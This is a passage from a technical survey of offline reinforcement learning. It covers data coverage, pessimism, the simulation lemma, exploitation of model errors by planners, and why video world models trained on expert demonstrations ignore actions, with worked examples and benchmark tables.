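Liu and colleagues split the loss into an estimation part and a decision part. The estimation part is the error of the remaining candidate value functions along the optimal policy's path. Completeness and single-policy coverage together control this error. The decision part is the risk of acting before knowing which candidate is right. In the three-stage problem, the data leave only a handful of candidates, but these differ on which first action is best.

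Three kinds of extra structure can limit the decision part. The first is a clear margin between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. The second, for continuous actions, is a definite rate at which value falls as the action moves away from the best one. The third is a different objective that subtracts a penalty for departing from a given reference policy, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Under this objective, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the best earlier result. This guarantee is for the penalised return, so it doesn't make the original three-stage problem easier.

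The type of pessimism also affects how much the learner can lose. Suppose two candidates for Q* remain in a state with two actions. In the first, x returns 1 and y returns 0. In the second, x returns 0.49 and y returns 0.51. Many algorithms based on Q* adopt the candidate whose best return is lowest. Here that is the second, so they choose y and lose 1 if the first candidate is right. Rating each action by its own worst case selects x, which loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues extend this safer principle to problems where the learner knows only the candidates for Q*.

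A penalty for deviating from a reference policy can replace pessimism, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies problems with finitely many states and actions under single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the number of episodes its algorithm needs grows only as 1/ε, but the bound contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. For H = 10 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 60,000. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the 1/ε rate. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the algorithm without pessimism needs this much data.

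### The same algorithms on different records

In theory, cloning should do well on expert data, and offline reinforcement learning should gain from worse data if the data still cover a good policy. Researchers test this by keeping the algorithm fixed and changing which policy produced the data. They have used the standard simulated-control datasets for this since 2020. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the random data as coming from an untrained policy, the expert data from a fully trained one, and the medium data from a policy with about a third of the expert's performance. Medium-expert data mix medium and expert data equally, and medium-replay data contain everything the medium policy did while it was learning.

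Studies from 2022 found a clear ranking on such benchmarks, with noisy expert data best and random data worst. Results like these led to the usual advice, stated by Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) in *Expert or not?*, to use cloning for high-quality data and offline reinforcement learning for mixed or poor data. They also propose scoring a dataset before training by how far its behaviour policy is from a random one. Two newer experiments support using cloning for high-quality data but show that random data can be the best kind.

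In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) built artificial control tasks whose optimal policy is known exactly. They recorded 50,000 steps from a policy that blends the optimal action with the output of a random network, and raised the random network's maximum share from 0 to 100%. They then trained policies on this data with behavior cloning and with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Each policy's score is 1 minus its average distance from the optimal action. Always choosing the middle of the action range scores about 0.75.

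| Maximum noise | Difficulty of the optimal policy | Recorded policy | Clone | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lowest | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 50% | Lowest | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| 100% | Lowest | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| 0% | Highest | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| 100% | Highest | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

Using the rewards did not improve the score on clean data. On noisy data, the clone only matched the average quality of the recorded behavior, while implicit Q-learning recovered almost half of the lost score. When the optimal policy was very complex, both methods came close to the trivial score even with perfect demonstrations, which Pleiss and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the dataset. The transitions in these tasks are designed to keep states spread over the whole space, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of bad actions rather than missing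 states.

van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, tested both together in factory scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines one at a time. They trained six algorithms on four records of the same kind of problem. The records came from simple dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm (which improves a population of schedules by selection and recombination), from both together, and from choosing at random. The results below give the percentage by which the finished schedule is longer than the best known one, so lower is better.

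| Method | Rules | Genetic algorithm | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded schedules | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.2 |
| Cloning | 29.1 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Their pessimistic method | 12.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.7 |

Cloning did best with the strongest teacher, while the pessimistic method, which lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, did best with the weakest. The pessimistic method beat the genetic algorithm only when it could generate 100 schedules and keep the best, which reduced its figure on random data to 5.9. Implicit Q-learning gained nothing from random data. Van Remmerden and colleagues see this as a sign that broad data help mainly when an algorithm's targets include unrecorded actions.

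They measured coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in a record, which is not the same as C. The random record had 7.7 times as many pairs as the rule-based one. Across these records and some further variants, records with more distinct pairs tended to lead to better schedules (a rank correlation of −0.95 with the percentage above), but the average quality of the recorded schedules was not significantly related to the results. The random record did contain more schedules per problem than the rule-based one (100 against 16), but the genetic algorithm's record contained 200 and led to worse results.

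Two features of scheduling make random data more useful. Every sequence of choices produces a complete schedule after the same number of steps, so random behaviour reaches late states as often as skilled behaviour does. The reward at each step is also exactly the delay that step adds to the schedule. But a randomly controlled walking robot soon falls over, and its data may contain thousands of distinct states but none that a good walker would visit. Steier notes that no algorithm can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour in states missing from the data.

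Van Remmerden and colleagues removed each feature separately on a smaller set of problems, where the four datasets had given results of 11.6 to 11.9%. When they cut recorded episodes short with a 10% chance at each step, the figure rose to 39.1% for random data and 27.4% for rule-based data. When they kept the episodes whole but replaced every negative reward with −1, random data again did worst, at 20.5%, compared with 17.6% for the genetic algorithm's data.

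## When a learned dynamics model can be trusted

A learner can fit a dynamics model to the recorded data and plan with it instead of estimating Q* directly. Low prediction error on the recorded steps does not guarantee a good plan, because the planner may use predictions for states and actions that are rare or missing in the data. The better the data cover the states and actions the planner considers, the more the model's accuracy carries over to the plan.

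### From one-step errors to returns

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted return by the errors in the model's one-step predictions. Suppose the learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. For each state-action pair, the model's error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between states to make the two distributions match. Let e_t be the average error over the state-action pairs that the policy visits at step t in the real environment.

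To compare the real return with the predicted one, imagine a series of hybrid episodes in which the world supplies the first few transitions and the model supplies the rest. At one end of the series the model supplies every transition, and at the other end the world does. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in who supplies the transition after some step t. The two versions of that transition lead to different states with probability e_t, and each of the H − t rewards still to come can then differ by at most 1. Adding up the differences gives

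|real return − predicted return| ≤ (H − 1)e₁ + (H − 2)e₂ + … + e_{H−1}.

If every e_t equals e, the sum is e × H(H − 1)/2. This grows roughly with the square of the horizon H because the model can predict a wrong transition at about H steps, and one wrong transition can make every later reward wrong.

In the road example, a policy that always steers correctly stays on the road and earns a return of 10 over ten steps. Suppose a model wrongly gives each correct action a 1% chance of putting the car on the verge. If the car can never leave the verge in the model, the predicted return is 9.56, just above the lemma's lower bound of 9.55. If the modeled car gets back on the road after one step, the predicted return is 9.91.

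Over 1,000 steps, the same formula allows an error of 4,995, although no return can exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting, since the usual proof lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step. They track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions instead, which shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − e per step. With known rewards, their bound is

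H − [1 − (1 − e)^H] / e,

or 900 in this case. No bound that uses only e and H can be tighter, and their proof uses a pair of environments equivalent to a road and a permanent verge.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It requires accurate predictions for every state and action, while the version above requires them only for those that occur under the policy. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson writes the lemma as an exact identity that weights each one-step error by how often that state and action would occur under the policy in the model, and by how much the later value depends on the error.

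Coverage limits the model's average error under the policy to at most C times its average error on the data, so the error in the policy's predicted return is at most H(H − 1) × C × (average error on the data). The factor is twice as large as before because the errors may all come early in the episode. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a variant that adds a term for the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy instead of multiplying by C. This bound also grows with the square of the effective horizon.

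Total variation treats a near miss as a complete miss. In a continuous space, a deterministic model that places the car 1 centimetre too far to the left has the maximum error of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures distances instead. If one-step predictions are off by at most Δ, and the dynamics stretch the gap between two states by a factor of at most K per step, the gap after n steps is at most

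Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

If Δ is 1 centimetre, the gap never exceeds 10 centimetres when K is 0.9, but it can reach 11.6 metres after 50 steps when K is 1.1.

All these results are upper bounds, and a model can predict badly and still evaluate every policy correctly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static has a large prediction error, but this doesn't affect its evaluation of policies because the static has no effect on reward.

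### How planning exploits model error

The lemma applies to any single policy, but a planner picks its policy because the model predicts a high return for it. As in the argument for pessimism, the planned policy can earn less than the best one because the model predicts too low a return for the best policy or too high a return for the planned one. Lobel and Parr bound this loss by the sum of the two prediction errors.

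Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means for a model learned from data. "Agnostic" means that they drop realizability, so the true dynamics need not be in the class of models. Their batch method draws transitions from a data distribution μ, fits the best model and computes a policy π̂ that minimises predicted cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, then for any comparison policy π′,

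cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + ε_plan + ½(C_π̂ + C_π′) × γ/(1 − γ)² × ε_model.

Here ε_plan is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ inside the model, which is small if the planner works well. The term ε_model is twice the average total variation error on the data. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is the discounted form of the squared horizon. C_π′ and C_π̂ are the two policies' concentrability coefficients, which come from applying the simulation lemma to each policy.

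Suppose γ is 0.9 and a deterministic model predicts the wrong next state on 1% of recorded transitions in a deterministic world. Then ε_model is 0.02 and the horizon factor is 90. If both coefficients are 1, a perfect planner loses at most 1.8 out of a possible total cost of 10. If C_π̂ is 10 and the other coefficient stays at 1, the limit rises to 9.9, which makes the bound practically worthless. Ross and Bagnell prove that the bound is tight, so a better analysis of the same method cannot remove the factor.

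When transitions are random, the learner can't measure ε_model directly, because each recorded step shows only one outcome from the distribution. Ross and Bagnell therefore also bound ε_model by the square root of twice the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the model. Choosing the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood minimises that divergence.

C_π′ is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee performance as good as that of a policy π′ that spends its time where there are no data. C_π̂, however, depends on the policy π̂ that the planner returns, which nobody knows until planning has finished. If the model underestimates the cost of a poorly recorded region, the planner tends to send the policy there, so a large C_π̂ is likely. When the data come from running a base policy, C_π̂ can be infinite and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than that policy.

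For example, suppose steering wrongly in the road example earns a bonus of 0.01 because it takes less effort, and the recorded driver always steers correctly. A model that always predicts "road" fits this record perfectly. In that model, steering wrongly at every step returns 10.1 over ten steps, compared with 10 for steering correctly, so the planner chooses to steer wrongly. In the staying version of the world, that plan returns only 1.01. Dann and colleagues call this failure simulator exploitation. They note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that an optimiser learns to visit repeatedly.

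More data from the same source reduces only the part of ε_model that comes from having a finite sample, which typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. If no model in the class is exactly right, some error remains, and the bound still multiplies it by C_π̂. Spreading the data uniformly over all state-action pairs is often the best choice for the batch method in the worst case, but the coefficients can then be as large as the number of pairs.

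### Adding data from the planned policies

Ross and Bagnell remove C_π̂ by collecting data from the policies that the planner produces. Their method adapts DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that collects expert actions in states the learner reaches. Each round has three parts:

1. Plan with the current model to get a policy.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half from the exploration distribution μ and half from running the policy.
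3. Add them to all the earlier data and refit the model.

To see why this works, let e_μ be the current model's average error on the exploration half and e_π̂ its average error on the policy's own half. The simulation lemma needs the policy's own error, e_π̂. The batch method has no data on it and must replace it with C_π̂ × e_μ. The iterative method can keep it, and because C_π′ is at least 1,

½(C_π′ e_μ + e_π̂) ≤ C_π′ × ½(e_μ + e_π̂).

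The last factor is the model's average error on the mixed data, so the bound depends only on C_π′. The exploration half has to remain in every round. If it became a tiny fraction of the data, the model could fit it poorly and might then underestimate the value of better policies.

In each round, e_π̂ is the model's error on data that arrive after the model is fitted. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a no-regret fitting procedure, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to all the data achieves this for many model classes. The guarantee then applies to the best policy in the sequence or to one chosen at random, though the last policy often does equally well.

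If the iterative method fails despite good planning and a well-chosen μ, the reason is that no model in the class fits the pooled data, which is visible as a high training error. The batch method can fail even when its training error is close to zero. However, the iterative method needs access to the real system in every round, which offline reinforcement learning rules out.

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. They used three exploration distributions: states and actions along the desired trajectory with a little noise, the steps of an expert controller, and that expert's steps with noise added to its controls. They repeated every experiment 20 times and compared average costs on test flights.

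In the hovering task, random forces and torques disturbed the helicopter, and the learner fitted a linear model. Each method received 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without control delay and 100 rounds with a one-step delay. With the delay, the current state no longer determines what happens next, so no model in the class can be exact. In both settings, batch fitting performed well with only one of the three data sources, while the iterative method did so with all three and improved faster. The iterative method eventually beat the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation that was less accurate in the states the disturbances produced.

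The other task was the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. The learner had to complete four rotations, using 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. The initial model could not produce the manoeuvre. The iterative method again beat batch fitting with every data source, and only the iterative method performed well with all of them. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which uses expert data in the first round only, plateaued on the hovering task and improved only slightly on the funnel.

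The methods received the same number of transitions, so the results support the theory about where the data should come from. But the first data source requires starting the helicopter in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in real flight.

Dann and colleagues search for harmful errors more directly. They define an artificial task that keeps the real dynamics but uses the model's prediction error at each step as the reward. If values change smoothly with the state, the model's error in predicting any policy's return in the original task is at most a constant times the highest return in the artificial task. A learner can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to find where the model needs more data. However, a policy with a high return in the artificial task may still have an accurate predicted return in the original one, because the model's errors can cancel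 out. In their experiments on control tasks, the approach reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers had long known that a model can fit its data well and still produce a poor controller. Ross and Bagnell describe the traditional remedy in system identification, the branch of control theory that builds models from measured behaviour. The engineer must vary the inputs enough to reveal all of the system's dynamics, a requirement called persistent excitation.

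The requirement is easiest to see in a linear system. Let x be a car's distance from the centre line and a the steering correction, and suppose that the true dynamics are x′ = x + a. A driver who always corrects half of the distance chooses a = −0.5x, so the record shows x′ = 0.5x at every step. Three very different models fit this record perfectly:

- x′ = x + a, which is correct;
- x′ = 0.5x, in which steering has no effect;
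- x′ = −a, in which the next position depends only on the steering.

More driving of the same kind can't separate them, because 0.5x + a is always zero. Persistent excitation rules out such gaps. For a linear model, it requires every weighted combination of the state and action variables to keep varying, with an average square above some fixed positive level, so that the features in the data span the whole feature space. Small random changes to the steering would satisfy this requirement. World models learned from video can face the same ambiguity about what an action does.

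If the dynamics are linear, even small variations eventually identify them everywhere, including far from the recorded positions. This depends on realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true dynamics. If the tyres start to slip at large steering angles, a linear model fitted to gentle driving will be wrong about sharp turns, however thoroughly the driver varied the steering near the centre line. Ross and Bagnell's bounds allow for such misfit, so they require data from the states the policy visits.

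### Pessimism over plausible models

An offline learner can't collect data from its planned policy, but it can plan for the possibility that the model is wrong. Kearns and Singh used an early form of this idea. Their algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. It then plans in a model where every transition out of the known states leads to a zero-reward state that the agent can't leave. If rewards are never negative and the model is exact for the known states, no policy can have a higher expected return in the model than in the real environment. Their aim was exploration, so the algorithm also used the model to look for policies that reach unknown states quickly.

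*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) extended pessimism to general classes of models. Its algorithm finds the model in the class that gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood, then keeps every model whose predictions on the recorded state-action pairs are close to that model's. Like the method of Xie and colleagues, it rates each policy by its lowest return in any remaining model and picks the policy with the highest rating.

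With the perfect driver's record, the remaining models include one in which steering wrongly puts the car on the verge permanently, so the corner-cutting plan's rating is at most 1.01. If the record is long enough, steering correctly has a rating close to 10, and the learner therefore stays on the road.

If the class contains the true dynamics and n is the number of recorded transitions, the loss relative to any comparison policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order

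(1 − γ)⁻² × √(C† × ln(|M|/δ) / n),

where |M| is the number of models in the class. The model-based coefficient C† compares a model's mean squared error under the comparison policy with its mean squared error on the data, and takes the largest ratio over all models in the class. It never exceeds C. As with the earlier pessimistic methods, the planned policy's coverage does not appear.

This is consistent with the result of Liu and colleagues that single-policy coverage is not enough even if the function class contains Q* and is complete. The results differ because a realizable model class contains the true dynamics, which determine the value of every policy, not just the best one. Uehara and Sun note that realizability is usually considered a stronger assumption for models than for value functions. They also show how to turn a realizable model class into a class of value functions that is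 complete for every policy in a chosen set.

Coverage can be much easier to achieve when the state has many components and each depends on only a few others. For this case, Uehara and Sun compare the distributions separately for each small group of components, so the data need to cover the values within each group but not every combination across the whole state.

Uehara and Sun's guarantee for pessimism needs no new data, but it assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for the iterative method holds even if every model in the class is wrong, but it requires access to the system to collect new data.

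### Averaging over plausible models

Planning for the worst plausible model can miss better actions when the data are poor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with two actions, only one of which appears in the data. The recorded action gives a reward of 1 with probability one half. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses it. A Bayesian learner maximises its average return over the models that remain plausible, weighted by their probability given the data. It tries the unrecorded action a few times and keeps it if it gives more reward. Over 100 choices, this approach loses a little reward when the unrecorded action is worse and gains much more when it is clearly better.

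The paper defines a coverage coefficient for each approach. Both use the ratio of a model's mean squared total variation error under a policy to the same error on the data. Robust concentrability is the largest such ratio over all plausible models. Bayesian concentrability averages the numerator and denominator separately over the models before dividing, and is never larger than robust concentrability.

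Suppose one model has a probability of 99% and a mean squared error of 0.0001, both on the data and under the policy. Another has a probability of 1%, fits the data exactly and has an error of 0.04 under the policy. The robust coefficient is infinite because the second model's ratio has a denominator of zero. The Bayesian coefficient is about 5.

The Bayesian version does not require every plausible model to have a finite ratio, but it adds no information about the state-action pairs missing from the data. If more data reduce the first model's error to 0.000001 and the probabilities stay the same, the Bayesian coefficient rises to about 405. The second model still contributes 0.0004 to the policy's average error, and no amount of data from the pairs already in the data can rule it out.

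Averaging over models also loses the main advantage of pessimism, a lower bound on the real return, so the learner may overestimate the return of the policy it chooses. The paper's guarantee therefore requires Bayesian coverage of both that policy and the best one, much as Ross and Bagnell's batch bound depends on C_π̂. Another theorem shows that the Bayesian policy can beat the robust one by a definite margin, but only in a specially constructed problem and with some positive probability.

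Uehara and Sun's definitions use the states a policy reaches under the true dynamics, while the newer paper's use the states it reaches under each candidate model. A wrong model can predict that a policy will reach states it would never reach in reality. In the returning road world, suppose a model predicts that correct steering has a 10% chance of leading to the verge and that a car on the verge stays there. For the perfect driver's record and policy, C is 1, but this model's ratio over ten steps is about 36. The ordinary coefficient therefore does not always bound the robust one under the newer definition.

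The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, represents the plausible models with 100 neural networks and trains a policy with memory on simulated episodes. It stops a simulated episode when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere on the recorded data. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the simulated episodes lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset. Many earlier methods stop after 20 steps or fewer to limit accumulated model error.

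Long runs help because they give less weight to the estimate of the remaining return at the end of the run, which tends to be too high without pessimism. With γ at 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.007 after 500. When the researchers stopped runs sooner, at a level of disagreement that only 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

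The best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on those datasets. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 with low-quality data and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderately varied behaviour. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. On one of these narrow datasets, collected by a medium-quality policy for a one-legged hopping robot, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common on these benchmarks, so the scores overstate what a learner with only the recorded data could achieve.

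## Why world models trained on demonstrations ignore the action

A video world model takes recent camera images and a sequence of commands, and generates the images that should follow. Robotics researchers use such models to evaluate policies, plan and produce extra training data. But models trained mainly on successful demonstrations often predict success regardless of the commands. The two main problems *VLAW* (2026) tries to fix are this over-optimism and poor physics when objects touch or bend.

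Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the problem in simulation. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered sequences to see which failed. They then gave 484 failing sequences to a released model that also predicts how well a task will end, with higher values meaning success. The model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5 and rated their successful counterparts only 0.002 higher on average.

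The driver who always corrects half of the car's distance from the centre line produces data that fit a model in which steering has no effect. Video demonstrations have the same problem. A skilled operator closes the gripper whenever its fingers are around the cup, so a model that sees fingers around the cup can predict that they will be closed in the next image without using the gripper command.

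Xu and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If every recorded action is a function of the situation, a = π(x), then any predictor f(x, a) gives the same output on every recorded example as h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which does not use the action as an input. A model can therefore ignore the action without increasing its training loss, though the proof doesn't show that a trained network will.

Ignoring the action leads to a high loss if the data contains the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeded and once with one that failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both examples the same probability of success. The average loss is lowest when that probability is one half, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each example. A predictor that uses the action can bring both losses close to zero.

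### A limit on what the action can explain

Most experts vary their actions a little, so using the action can help a model predict the next state. The mutual information I(A; S′ | S) measures how much it can help, as the average reduction in uncertainty about the next state S′ from learning the action A when the state S is already known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

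Suppose a car comes to a fork where left and right lead to different roads, and an expert goes left 95% of the time. Without the action, the uncertainty about the next road is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits.

Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the next state, so the action provides 0.29 bits of information. It would provide 1 bit if the driver chose uniformly at random, 0.01 bits if the driver went left 99.9% of the time, and 0 bits if the driver always went left. When the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the next state, these figures are also the most that using the action can reduce the average loss.

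Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, use mutual information to limit how much a model's predictions can gain from knowing the action. They call this gain the explained action information:

Î = E[KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p̂_π(· | s)) − KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p̂(· | s, a))].

Here p is the true distribution of the next state and p̂ is the model's prediction. The term p̂_π averages the model's predictions over the actions that policy π might choose, so the first divergence is the error without the action and the second is the error with it. The expectation is over states from some distribution ρ and actions from π. Their Theorem 1 states that

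Î ≤ I(A; S′ | S),

where the mutual information comes from the true dynamics with the same ρ and π. The proof uses Bayes' rule to turn predictions of the next state into guesses about which action led from one state to the other. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the correct guess and the model's, which can't be negative.

At the fork, a model that ignores the action scores 0, and a perfect model scores 0.29 bits with the 95/5 expert. A model that predicts the correct road with probability 0.9 after either action scores 0.20 bits with this expert. The same model scores 0.85 bits with the driver who chooses uniformly, so the difference comes entirely from the policy.

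The theorem holds for any model, regardless of how it was trained. Even a perfect simulator scores only 0.29 bits with the 95/5 expert, because this expert's actions are so predictable. Bateman and colleagues present the result as a ceiling set by the training data, which is correct if the model is scored on the same states and policy that produced the data. When another policy chooses the actions, the ceiling changes, and a model trained on the expert's data may still reach the new ceiling.

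This can happen in two ways. The first is by recording much more of the same slightly varied behaviour. In 20 visits to the fork, there is a 36% chance that the expert never goes right, but 1,000 visits contain about 50 right turns, which is enough to learn where they lead. The second is by generalising, since a model that has seen right turns at other forks may predict this one correctly. When I(A; S′ | S) is low, a model will therefore probably learn the effects of actions slowly, but it may still learn them.

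### More demonstrations or different ones

Bateman and colleagues observed slow learning of this kind in Four Rooms, a small grid world with deterministic dynamics where they could check every state and action. With 150 expert trajectories, the model ignored the command and predicted the result of the expert's most likely action. With 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it followed nearly every command. The experts were trained policies that chose actions with some randomness, so the larger dataset contained many more of the rare alternatives. It also gave the model more to generalise from, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

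Collecting different data can be much more efficient. Action Influence Maximization (AIM) trains a policy to collect informative transitions, using a reward with two parts. The first is how much seeing the next state raises the probability of the action taken, compared with its probability under the existing data. The second is larger in states that are rare in the data. After every 100 episodes, AIM re-estimates the reward and updates the policy, keeping it close to behaviour already in the data.

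They tested AIM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The main measure was how well the predicted video reproduced the pixels of the arm's end-effector, the tip that pushes the block. When a weak cloned policy chose the actions, a model trained on about 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 AIM episodes matched one trained on 300,000 demonstrations, about 85 times as much data, over ten-step predictions. Adding 500 episodes of random behaviour or standard exploration instead gave no consistent improvement on this measure.

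A second test used sharper images and 33-step predictions, and also scored predictions of the block. In the results below, a score of 1 is perfect. The recovery data come from a policy that switches between the expert and a random walk. The push-away policy moves the block away from its usual target.

| Training data | Arm, cloned policy | Block, cloned policy | Arm, push-away policy | Block, push-away policy |
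|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

Using a hundred times as many demonstrations barely improved predictions of the arm under the cloned policy, while AIM nearly doubled the score. But AIM added little for the block under the push-away policy, where the 300,000 demonstrations did much better. The arm's position follows almost directly from its commands, whereas the block moves only on contact. The 3,000 recovery episodes did about as well as the 300,000 demonstrations on the block and better on the arm, without a designed reward.

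These results support collecting more varied data, but not necessarily the theory behind AIM's reward. For the arm under the cloned policy, the information part alone gave 0.483 and the rarity part alone gave 0.481, almost the same as using both. Bateman and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so the differences may partly reflect chance in training.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026) conclude more broadly, in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". They use "hallucination" for predicted video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, along with the actions and rewards. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other 10 for testing.

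The model has an encoder that compresses each image, a dynamics model that predicts the next compressed image, and a decoder that turns it back into pixels. Hansen and Wang describe three failures:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the dynamics model predicts much the same future whatever the action.
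- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer prediction contains impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They also propose three warning signs that need no extra training. The first is how much a predicted image changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it. The second is how much the prediction moves during the last steps of generating it from noise. The third is how much predictions differ when generation starts from different noise. They divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video.

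These signs measure the model's uncertainty, so their success does not show that poor coverage is the cause. Hansen and Wang also tested more direct measures of the data. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a task with the problem above a task without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Measure | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| The three warning signs | 0.87–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |
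| Motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The number of frames barely predicts divergence, which fits the view that quantity alone is not what matters. But distance to the training examples, the closest of these measures to coverage, predicts divergence less well than simple motion does. This weakens the claim that coverage matters but doesn't refute it, because distance between images is a crude measure of coverage.

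### Separating coverage from quantity

To correct an imbalance in the training set, Hansen and Wang's first intervention continued training on the same data but sampled every task equally often. The 20 tasks with the most frames make up 26% of the set and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang measured how much the model follows the actions by dividing its error with shuffled actions by its error with the correct ones. A ratio of 1 means the model ignores the actions. Equal sampling for the dynamics model raised the ratio by 0.27, compared with 0.02 when it trained for the same number of steps with ordinary sampling.

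This rules out new data and longer training overall as explanations. However, equal sampling also gives the small tasks more training steps, so the model may have been undertrained on them before. Equal sampling also can't fill a real gap in coverage, since a state-action pair that is missing from the data is still missing after reweighting.

In the second intervention, which does add data, Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the model on 10 familiar and 10 new tasks, using one data source at a time and 50 trajectories per task from each. "Curiosity" data come from a planner that searches for trajectories where the first warning sign is high. The results for the new tasks are below. Video quality is the gain in decibels over repeating the last real frame, and the task score comes from planning with the model.

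| Fine-tuning data | Action ratio | Video quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 1.55 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Expert | 2.04 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Human play | 2.42 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 2.34 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Each single-source dataset had the same number of trajectories, so the differences between them come from the kind of data. The combined dataset had several times as many, so its small advantage could come from quantity. Matching the training data to the intended use also helps. On test videos of human play, training on human play gave a gain of 5.6 decibels, compared with 3.0 for expert data, while on expert videos the expert data did slightly better. This is expected if coverage is defined relative to a policy.

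Fine-tuning on expert data did not make this model ignore actions. The ratio was as high as after fine-tuning on random data, perhaps because pretraining had already included many deliberately altered expert actions. The task score was lower after fine-tuning on random data than with no fine-tuning. The scores come from only three episodes per task, and they don't measure the world model alone because the planner starts its search from a cloned policy.

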